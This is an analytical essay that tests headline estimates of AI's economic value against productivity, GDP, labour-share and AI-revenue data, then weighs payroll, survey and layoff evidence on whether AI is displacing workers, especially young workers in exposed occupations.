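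The table applies the same calculation to other estimates, treating a share of pay as a share of hours. Neither Cognizant nor Chopra and colleagues gave a date, so the last column shows only what would happen if employers realised the whole amount in six years.

| Case | Hours freed | Rise in productivity | Growth a year over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth at the average rate since 1947 | 12% | 13% | 2.1% |
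| Chopra and colleagues, all exposed skills | 11.7% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Anthropic, added to the average rate | 21% | 26% | 3.9% |
| Yee and colleagues, midpoint for 2030 | 27% | 37% | 5.4% |
| Cognizant, all exposed work | 42% | 72% | 9.5% |

If productivity grows at its ordinary rate of 2.1% a year, then after six years the economy could make the same goods and services with 12% fewer hours of work, which is about as much as the whole Iceberg Index. An estimate of that size is easy to believe over a decade or two. At the same rate, the productivity rise implied by Cognizant's total would take about 26 years.

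The McKinsey figure is the easiest to test because it has a date, and productivity growth is behind schedule. Productivity rose by 1.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and by 2.1% in the year after that. Together that is about 4%, or slightly more after later revisions. For total growth to reach 37% by late 2030, productivity would have to grow by about 7% a year for the next four years.

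### How defenders of the large estimates can reply

Yee and colleagues attribute about half of the value of the automation that McKinsey counts to technology that existed before generative AI. That half corresponds to roughly 14% of hours if pay is evenly spread. Freeing 14% of hours in six years takes productivity growth of 2.5% a year, not far above the historical average. This part of the forecast may do little more than continue the trend, which has always included replacing people with machines. For the same reason, Goldman Sachs' economists added only part of AI's contribution to their own growth figures.

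But generative AI would still have to add nearly 3 points a year to growth beyond the trend, which is more than Anthropic expects even if every employer adopts AI. Treating the whole trend as automation also overstates automation's share, since better-educated workers and improved management contribute to it.

The estimates are easier to defend if most of the adoption is still to come. If adoption follows an S-curve with a midpoint in 2030 and takes five years to go from 10% to 90%, only about 5% of the rise between 2024 and 2030 would have happened by 2026. Generative AI would have added about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth so far, which is close to the growth in time savings that workers report in Bick and colleagues' survey. If going from 10% to 90% takes ten years instead, 19% of the rise would have happened by 2026, and the gain should already be easier to see.

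So productivity data from 2026 can't refute the estimate for 2030. But the same S-curve implies that almost all of generative AI's contribution would have to arrive in the next four years, at about 4 points a year on top of the trend. If productivity is still growing at 2% or 3% a year by the end of 2028, hardly any version of the 27% figure will still be plausible.

Freed time may also go into things that nobody counts as output. If the office's 27 spare hours go into longer meetings, better-worded emails or paid early finishes on Fridays, measured productivity stays the same. A doctor who spends the time listening to patients is doing better work, but the statistics may record the same number of appointments. The official productivity measure also covers only the nonfarm business sector, so it misses time saved in government offices and public schools.

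This argument defends estimates of labour value better than it defends growth forecasts. Yee and colleagues said that GDP was outside the scope of their analysis, so workers could free up hours worth $2.9 trillion without any change showing up in the productivity data. The argument doesn't work for an estimate of "labor productivity", because that is a claim about measured output per hour.

### How far to trust the productivity data

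Quarterly figures are too erratic for this purpose. Productivity rose 1.9% over the year to the third quarter of 2025, but its annualised rate for that quarter alone was 4.9%. By the first quarter of 2026, the annualised rate had fallen to 0.3%, revised from an initial 0.8% (Quartz, 2026). GDP growth is just as erratic. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) charts annualised rates of 0.1% in early 2025, 4% one quarter later and 0.2% at the end of that year.

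The starting date also affects how strongly productivity data seem to show that AI is already transforming the economy. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* measures from the beginning of 2023, when growth started to speed up, and finds productivity growth of 2.7% a year. Anthropic measured from 2019 and found 1.8%. Starting when growth picked up raises the average, and ChatGPT was only a few weeks old at the time, so AI probably didn't cause the initial pickup.

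Productivity data are also revised after publication. In early 2026, BLS (2026) lowered its count of hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised average productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. That 0.2-point revision is twice the net 0.1 points of GDP growth that Goldman Sachs currently attributes to AI. National data are therefore poorly suited to detecting effects as small as Acemoglu's or Arnon's, but an extra 3 or 4 points of growth a year would stand out within a couple of years.

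### Comparing the totals with AI revenue

AI companies' sales are a useful check on the estimated savings, because employers should be willing to pay for AI if it saves them a lot of money. In Bick and colleagues' survey, the time AI saved was worth about $240 billion a year at average wages. If AI costs a quarter of what it saves, as in the toy economy, American workplaces should be paying AI companies about $60 billion a year.

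Ordinary subscriptions could barely produce that much. A $30-a-month subscription for every one of the country's 155.5 million jobs would bring in $56 billion a year, and only 39% of employed adults use generative AI at work in a given week. Larger sums have to come from agents. Applying the usual discounts to Cognizant's $4.5 trillion implies AI revenue of about $230 billion. To reach that, some 22 million people would each have to spend $856 a month, as much as the developers in He and colleagues' study. This is possible, but the United States has far fewer than 22 million software developers, so people in other occupations would have to start using agents just as heavily.

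These figures help in interpreting AI companies' accounts, but they are easy to misuse. A company's total revenue includes sales to private users and customers abroad. Adding up the revenue of several AI companies counts some money twice, because model developers pay part of their revenue to the cloud companies that run their models.

Low revenue doesn't prove that savings are small, either, because competition between suppliers can leave most of the benefit with customers. Judged by sales, free web search would have appeared to have very little value. High revenue is somewhat stronger evidence, since companies rarely pay large bills for years for something that doesn't help them. But they may do so for a year or two while they experiment, and Kumar and colleagues themselves cite an MIT analysis that found 95% of AI projects failing.

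### Why investment in AI raises GDP by itself

GDP includes new buildings, machines and software, so building a data centre raises GDP during construction, whether or not the finished centre saves any work.

This effect is currently large. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the first official estimate. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%, and investment in software at 9.6%. GDP growth was first estimated at 3.4%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis later raised that to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending had been higher than it first estimated.

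By a rough calculation, business investment accounted for about 45% of recent growth in real GDP, although it makes up 16% of GDP. In the FRED figures for the second quarter, real GDP was about $500 billion higher than a year earlier, and business investment was about $223 billion higher. These figures predate a revision in September, and the investment figure includes factories, vehicles and other things unrelated to AI.

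They also ignore imports. If an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the purchase adds nothing to it. Rainey reports that imports of AI-related goods held back growth in the third quarter, and that data centres squeezed out home building, which fell at an annual rate of 3.3%. On net, the AI boom therefore adds a good deal less to GDP than the investment figures suggest.

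Strong GDP growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence on whether AI is replacing labour. An economy could grow quickly for several years by building data centres that turn out to be useless. Output per hour is a better test of labour value than GDP, and it grew at its ordinary pace. But it is also affected by this problem, because productivity can rise when workers get more equipment, whatever the equipment is for.

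Investment can also make productivity look worse just when firms are making the most progress. Companies often have to reorganise work, retrain staff and clean up records before they benefit from a new technology. The hours spent on this count as labour, but most of what it creates doesn't count as output.

### What a falling labour share can show

A large shift of work from people to machines ought to show up in the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income (GDI). The International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Common Dreams (2026) quotes a figure from Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, that puts workers' share of national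 income in the second quarter at 54.7%, also a record low. The two figures use different definitions, so the gap between them doesn't show a fall between the quarters.

If $4.5 trillion of pay went to the owners of firms and AI systems while GDP stayed the same and the displaced workers earned nothing, labour's share of GDP would fall by about 14 points, to 36%. With the McKinsey figure of $2.9 trillion, it would fall to about 41%. In the second quarter of 2026, compensation was about 50.3% of GDP, down from 51.2% a year earlier. That drop equals about $270 billion a year, so nothing on the scale of the headline totals has happened yet.

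The $270 billion happens to be close to the $240 billion of time that workers say AI saves them, but the data don't support the conclusion that AI has moved this money from workers to owners. Saving time hasn't lowered people's pay. Total wages and salaries were 3.9% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, though they grew more slowly than the rest of the economy's income.

Corporate profits rose by $590 billion a year over the second and third quarters of 2026 together, while wages and salaries rose by $217 billion. AI companies and their suppliers earned some of the increase in profits, but so did other companies. A New York Times headline listed by The Fiscal Times puts the American oil industry's profits during the Iran war at more than $130 billion. Oil profits would reduce labour's share of income even without AI.

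The decline also started too early for generative AI to have caused it. According to Common Dreams, the labour share was at least 60% for six decades until the recession that began around 2008, and has been lower since. In the FRED series, wages and salaries fell from 44.5% of GDI in 2020 to 42.7% in 2022, and stayed there in 2023 and 2024, the first two full years after ChatGPT's release.

The AI boom probably lowers the labour share in one way that doesn't involve replacing anyone. GDI includes depreciation, the value that buildings and machines lose as they age. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so a country that fills its data centres with them needs to set aside more of its income to replace them, which leaves a smaller share for pay.

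AI could take over trillions of dollars' worth of tasks without reducing labour's share of income, so a steady share wouldn't disprove a large estimate either. If AI takes over routine work and raises the value of what people still do, as in Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring jobs, pay can rise along with output. Displaced workers may also find new jobs at similar wages.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

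Kumar and colleagues report that in its first forecast, three years ago, Cognizant expected AI exposure scores to rise by 2% a year, but they have risen by 9% a year. The average score is already 30% higher than the level Cognizant had expected it to reach after most of a decade. Kumar and colleagues present this as a reason to stop worrying about a bubble.

By Cognizant's measure, AI's abilities are years ahead of schedule, yet productivity is growing no faster than its average since 1947. More generous grading may explain part of the rise in the scores, but if exposure soon turned into output, such a fast rise should have had a visible effect somewhere by now. Cognizant hasn't raised its GDP estimate to match, and the essay repeats the $1 trillion that Cognizant announced when it thought exposure would grow slowly.

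AI's contribution is still far smaller than the 1.5 points a year that Goldman Sachs forecast, but this doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Its ten-year period starts only after wide adoption, and Goldman Sachs later wrote that the boost might start in 2027. The lowest forecasts, from Acemoglu and Arnon, fit the record best so far, but the lowest forecast would also fit best in the early years of any technology that spreads slowly, even one that later transformed the economy.

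Something similar happened with computers. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that they could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Anyone who had used those statistics to dismiss forecasts about computing would have seemed right for several years, until growth picked up in the late 1990s. Anthropic notes that its forecast would return TFP growth to the rates of the late 1990s and of the 1960s and 1970s, so a gain of that size has precedents. McKinsey's midpoint for 2030 implies growth of 5.4% a year, more than two and a half times the average since 1947.

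## Automated tasks and lost jobs

National productivity and income data show no transfer of work from people to AI on the scale of the headline totals. More detailed data, which follow particular occupations, age groups and employers over time, show fairly ordinary employment in most of the jobs that AI could affect. The exception is that employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties into those jobs, and economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

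### Why 40% of the pay isn't 40% of the jobs

The exposed work in the toy economy equals the work of 90 of its 250 people, but it is spread across all 250, from 60% of a clerk's week to 10% of a carer's. Automating it would therefore leave everyone with some work to do. To employ fewer people, a firm has to combine what is left of several jobs into one. A call centre with 500 staff can do that fairly easily, but a dentist with one receptionist can at most cut the receptionist's hours.

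The share of hours saved is also smaller than the exposure score. If employers use AI for half of the exposed work and it saves 30% of the time, as in the earlier example, each clerk saves 9% of the working week, or 3.6 hours. The same amount of clerical work then takes 91 clerks instead of 100.

Whether nine clerks lose their jobs depends on demand. Suppose the clerks' employers sell clerical work, their only costs are pay and the AI, the AI costs a quarter of what it saves, and competition forces them to pass the rest of the saving on to customers. The price of the work then falls by about 7%. If customers buy the same amount as before, the firms need 91 clerks. If customers buy about 2% more for each 1% off the price, sales grow by 15% and the firms need 105 clerks. The table also shows the extreme case in which AI does all the exposed work.

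| | Fall in price | Clerks needed if customers buy the same amount | Clerks needed if customers buy 2% more for each 1% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI saves 9% of clerks' time | 7% | 91 | 105 |
| AI saves 60% of clerks' time | 45% | 40 | 132 |

The constant-demand column is probably closer to the truth for clerks, while the last column may be closer for software developers, who have backlogs of work. Employment can therefore move in opposite directions in two occupations with the same exposure score.

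Firms can also shrink without dismissing anyone. Suppose 15 of the 100 clerks retire or move to other jobs each year. An employer who needs only 91 clerks hires six people that year instead of 15. Employment falls by 9% and hiring falls by 60%. The loss falls on the people who would have been hired, many of whom are young.

Earlier forecasts had the same problem of turning tasks into jobs. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne rated whole occupations and estimated that 47% of American workers were in those at high risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. In 2016, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used survey data on what individual workers do and put the share of jobs at high risk at about 9%, because most people in the high-risk occupations also did things that computers couldn't. The United States has more jobs now than it had in 2013, and unemployment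 is about 4%. As a forecast of lost jobs, the 47% has been badly wrong so far, but the estimate isn't quite refuted, because it described what technology might be able to do and has several years left to run.

Forecasts about offshoring did no better. Anthropic's researchers cite a prominent estimate that about a quarter of American jobs could move abroad, but a decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

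### Employment in exposed occupations

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate still fell to 4%. One weak month is poor evidence about AI, since interest rates, tariffs and wars also affect hiring. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with the rest removes some of the effect of those other factors.

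The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists 18 occupations that it regards as exposed to AI, which together have about 10 million jobs. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in them fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Customer service representatives and certain kinds of secretaries and salespeople lost the most. If these occupations had grown as fast as total employment, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs, which is less than 0.1% of American employment.

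The payroll company ADP found a gap of the same size a year later. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in July 2026 was 0.1% higher than a year earlier in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% higher in the least exposed ones.

There is less evidence of an effect on unemployment. Anthropic compared the quarter of American workers most exposed to AI, by its own measure of observed exposure, with the 30% who had no exposure. Any change in the gap between their unemployment rates since ChatGPT's release has been too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers estimate that they could have detected a change of about one percentage point. They have not seen a recession confined to office workers that doubled their unemployment from 3% to 6%, which would have been large enough to detect.

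Government forecasters expect a mild effect in the longer run. Anthropic found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of an occupation's growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of observed exposure. If that pattern held, employment of programmers, whose exposure is 75%, would grow 4.5 points less over the decade than employment in an occupation with no exposure. Past forecasts of this kind have been little better than extending existing trends, so the current ones are weak evidence either way.

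### What happened to Danish workers who used AI

The American comparisons sort people by what AI could do in their jobs, but lack data on whether they or their employers use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, collected that data in Denmark by surveying people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. The latest round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The economists linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation, and compared how these changed for chatbot users and similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

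They found no effect on pay or hours, and their data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day, among people who reported large gains, or in any of the 11 occupations. Employers that encouraged chatbot use didn't differ from other employers in hiring, dismissals or pay.

A 2% limit is tight enough to be informative. Workers in the United States estimate that AI saves 2.2% of all work hours, or roughly 5.6% of the hours of those who use it. If Danish users had saved half as much, and their employers had cut their hours to match, Humlum and Vestergaard would have detected the drop of about 2.8%.

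Most chatbot users (85%) said they put the time they saved into other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with active chatbot policies had taken on new kinds of work, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. Users were more likely than non-users to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. There were too few of them to change average earnings, and their earnings may have been going to rise anyway.

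The study offers limited reassurance about 2026. Its records end in December 2024, when few employers had agents that could carry out long jobs on their own. Its method also misses changes that affect AI users and non-users alike. If customers ask a chatbot instead of calling a help line, help lines lose work whether or not their staff use AI.

Firms' own reports are similar to the Danish records. In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, generative AI was widespread, but firms saw little effect on employment or revenue per worker.

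### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign of displacement comes from ADP's payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employed 3.5 million to 5 million people full-time. They sorted occupations into five groups by their 2023 β scores and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

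Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and in the most exposed group by about 4%, so there was no general collapse. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs young workers held in the most exposed groups at the start, there were 89 at the end. There would have been 110 if employment had grown as it did in the other groups, so the shortfall is 19%. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

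Many articles still quote 13%, from the paper's first version in August 2025. That figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. By the simpler measure the economists now prefer, the gap was 15% in the July 2025 data, so it has widened by about four points in a year, not six.

The decline came from slower hiring, as it did for the clerks in the toy economy. Young people in exposed jobs haven't been quitting or losing them any faster than others. Departures fell in all groups after 2022, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Base pay hasn't diverged either, although the records don't include bonuses or shares.

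The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment has been flat or growing where people mostly work alongside it. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about ten points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation, which is roughly the difference between an average occupation and a clearly above-average one. The effect shrinks steadily with age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and less good at what people learn on the job.

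The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates these results every month, reports large declines among young software developers and customer service staff and growth among young home health aides. The October 2026 update found that the gap was still growing.

Even so, the shortfall is small compared with the headline totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A shortfall of 21 jobs per 100 among those young workers comes to about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample. If the whole country looked like the sample, AI had caused the whole gap and young workers earned average pay, the missing jobs would be worth a little under $100 billion a year, or about 2% of Cognizant's $4.5 trillion. All three assumptions raise the estimate.

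In January 2026, Tyler Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated that if every young worker missing from the jobs most exposed to AI had become unemployed, it would have raised the national unemployment rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

### What national surveys show

The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, covers the whole country but far fewer people than ADP. Researchers using it have generally found the same pattern in a weaker form. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared young workers in exposed and other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. It found that young people's relative employment in exposed jobs fell by about an eighth. But the number of young people in those jobs barely changed. Most of the relative fall came from growth elsewhere, so the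 result is less alarming than it sounds.

Anthropic used the same survey to count how many people aged 22 to 25 start a new job each month. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which they start jobs in the most exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, a drop that is barely statistically significant. The rate for unexposed occupations has held steady at about 2% a month. Some of the people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to college.

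*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) helps explain why a hiring slowdown is hard to see in the national totals. Employment of people under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 8%, but since they are only about a quarter of the workforce, that lowered total employment in those occupations by only about 2%. Unemployment among young people in these occupations didn't rise, because people who never got a job in an occupation don't count as unemployed in it.

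Researchers can get around that problem by looking at recent graduates as a group. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first when AI was used widely enough at work to have a measurable effect. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job raised the rate by almost two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion.

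This result is hard to reconcile with a large displacement of graduates, but not with a small one. Graduates who can't find work as analysts may take jobs in shops or hospitals. They would then count as employed, but with lower pay and a slower start to their careers.

### Other explanations for the hiring slump

Interest rates are the main rival explanation. They rose sharply in 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job adverts fell more in AI-exposed occupations than in others, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They argue that this timing fits interest rates better than AI. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, also dates the drop in hiring of young workers in AI-exposed occupations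 in the US and the UK to 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. In their occupation-level estimates, employment of young workers fell about 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, with or without an adjustment for interest-rate sensitivity. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. The adjustment is imperfect because the interest-rate data are less detailed than the exposure scores and don't distinguish young workers from old ones.

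The critics were partly right about timing. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) reports that after adjusting for changes at each firm, the decline becomes clear only in 2024. The economists accept that something other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. The later start makes AI a more plausible cause of the remaining decline, because few firms could have automated much in early 2023 with a chatbot released only weeks earlier.

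Critics also attribute the gap to overhiring by technology firms, the shift to remote work and the disruption of the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). But the gap remains when technology firms and computing occupations are removed from the payroll data, and adjusting for remote work only narrows it from 18 points to about 15. Torsten Slok, an economist at Apollo Global Management, blames a job market with little hiring or firing, which is hardest on people looking for their first job. Brynjolfsson told Fortune that "whatever it is", the effect is "not going away", though a lasting gap could also have a cause other than AI.

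Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 18-point gap to about 9 points. In a larger set of firms, the adjustment cuts a 19-point gap to about 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Much of the gap may come from a drop in demand for new graduates that is unrelated to AI. But AI may instead be replacing the knowledge that a degree provides, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't separate these two possibilities.

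The sample is another reason for caution because it contains large firms that stayed with ADP for years and overrepresents exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) reports that the gap is larger in this sample than in national surveys, mostly because of education, health care and public administration. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, although they had returned to roughly their earlier positions by November 2022.

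In Danish records, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but workplaces that had adopted chatbots didn't account for it. At least up to the end of 2024, then, either something else was reducing young people's employment there or AI was doing so in a way that reached employers who hadn't adopted it. In the United States, AI probably explains part of the gap, because the losses are concentrated where people use it to automate work. The evidence doesn't show whether that part is a fifth or most of it.

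### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026), and blamed AI for 28% of them (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). They attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, 160% more than a year earlier, and 214,218 since the firm began counting such cuts in 2023, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网, which cites the same report (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

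The jobs that employers have cut so far this year and attributed to AI would be worth about $10 billion a year at the average American wage. They are less than 0.1% of all jobs.

Total announced cuts fell by 41% compared with the same months of 2025. More than half of the drop came from government cuts, which fell by 92%, from roughly 300,000 to 23,794, after an unusual year for public employees. The lower total therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the AI figures. Hiring plans are up by 36%.

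A company's stated reason for a layoff is weak evidence of what caused it. Executives may prefer telling investors that AI has made staff unnecessary to admitting that sales are poor or that they hired too many people. "Because of AI" can also mean different things. Angelo reports that the payments company Block cut nearly half its staff and credited automation, while the software firm Atlassian cut 10% to free up money for AI investment. Atlassian's cuts don't show that AI could do the work of the people who lost their jobs. The Next Web reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut 1,100 jobs and then enlarged its engineering team by 45%.

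One useful test is whether the company's plan names the work that AI will change. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) attributes this test to Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods maker, comes closer to passing it than most, since it has named the department (product supply), the size of the reduction (20% to 30%) and the date (2030). Consumer goods makers and insurers contributed to the November increase, along with technology firms. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008.

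The count may also miss a good deal, because it leaves out quiet layoffs at small firms, contractors whose contracts lapse and jobs that nobody advertised. Asking workers is one way to check. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion.

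If 3% of workers nationally had lost a job to AI, that would be more than four million people, over 20 times as many as employers have announced. Fewer than 40 respondents make up that 3%, and an employee who loses a job rarely knows the real reason. Employers' announcements probably understate the job losses and workers' answers probably overstate them, which leaves a very wide range.

### Cognizant's 1,500 graduates

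Cognizant repeated its $4.5 trillion estimate when it announced that it would hire 1,500 American graduates this year. It also plans a new family of AI jobs for 15,000 people. The Next Web points out that the company never said whether these would be new employees or existing staff with new titles. Cognizant's chief executive, Kumar, believes that AI will create many more jobs than it displaces.

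The hires are consistent with the estimate. Cognizant sells AI systems to other companies, so it needs more staff if its customers automate a lot of work. In one project, Cognizant's team built 17 AI agents for a food-service company and saved each account manager about 11 hours a week, more than a quarter of a 40-hour week. The food-service company could serve a third more customers with the same managers, or serve the same customers with a quarter fewer managers. Cognizant's hiring wouldn't show which it chose.

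### Late displacement or potential that never converts

Cognizant estimates that AI could do or help with work worth about 42% of American pay. But workers say it saves them 2.2% of their hours, and employment in exposed occupations is about a percentage point behind other occupations.

One possibility is that the job losses are coming but delayed, because employers are still connecting AI to their systems and learning which work they can trust it with. They reduce staff by not replacing people who leave, which is slow and attracts little attention. If 7% of a department's staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, the department is about 25% smaller after four years without any layoffs, which would meet Procter & Gamble's target. On this reading, the weak hiring of young people would be the start of larger job losses. Matt Sigelman of the Burning Glass Institute, a think tank that studies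 the workforce, told Fortune that disruption would take longer and might be more subtle than people assume, but could be just as significant overall as Cognizant projects.

On the other reading, most of the potential automation never leads to lost jobs. People use the time they save for other tasks, customers buy more of what has become cheaper, and employers still pay people to do the parts of a job that AI can't. If so, exposure scores describe how much work will change, as the Danish surveys suggest, but are a poor guide to how many people will do it. The offshoring forecast was a similarly poor guide to job losses.

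The two readings lead to different predictions, some of which researchers can already check.

| Measure | If displacement is late | If most of the potential never converts | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap at ages 22 to 25 | Keeps widening and spreads to older workers | Levels off or closes | 19%, up from 15% a year earlier, with faint signs up to age 34 |
| Departures from exposed jobs | Eventually rise | Stay in line with other jobs | Lower than in 2022 |
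| Unemployment in exposed occupations | Rises by a point or more compared with other jobs | Moves with the rest | No clear difference |
| Employers that adopt AI | Shrink compared with similar employers | Employ about as many people | No difference in Denmark up to December 2024 |

Three of the four rows currently support the view that automation potential mostly doesn't turn into lost jobs. But unemployment and departures would change last if firms shrink by hiring less, and the Danish evidence is two years old. The only measure that has changed is the gap among young workers, which is also the one most likely to change early.

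The answer may also differ by occupation. Customer service representatives and junior software developers do work that customers or managers can specify, check and hand to a machine. In the payroll data, employment is already falling among the youngest workers in both occupations, although it is still growing among older ones. Teaching involves much less of this kind of work, although Cognizant scores it at 49%. If AI displaces the representatives but only changes the teachers' work, a national total that adds the two occupations together will be partly right, but no single rate for converting dollars to jobs will fit both.
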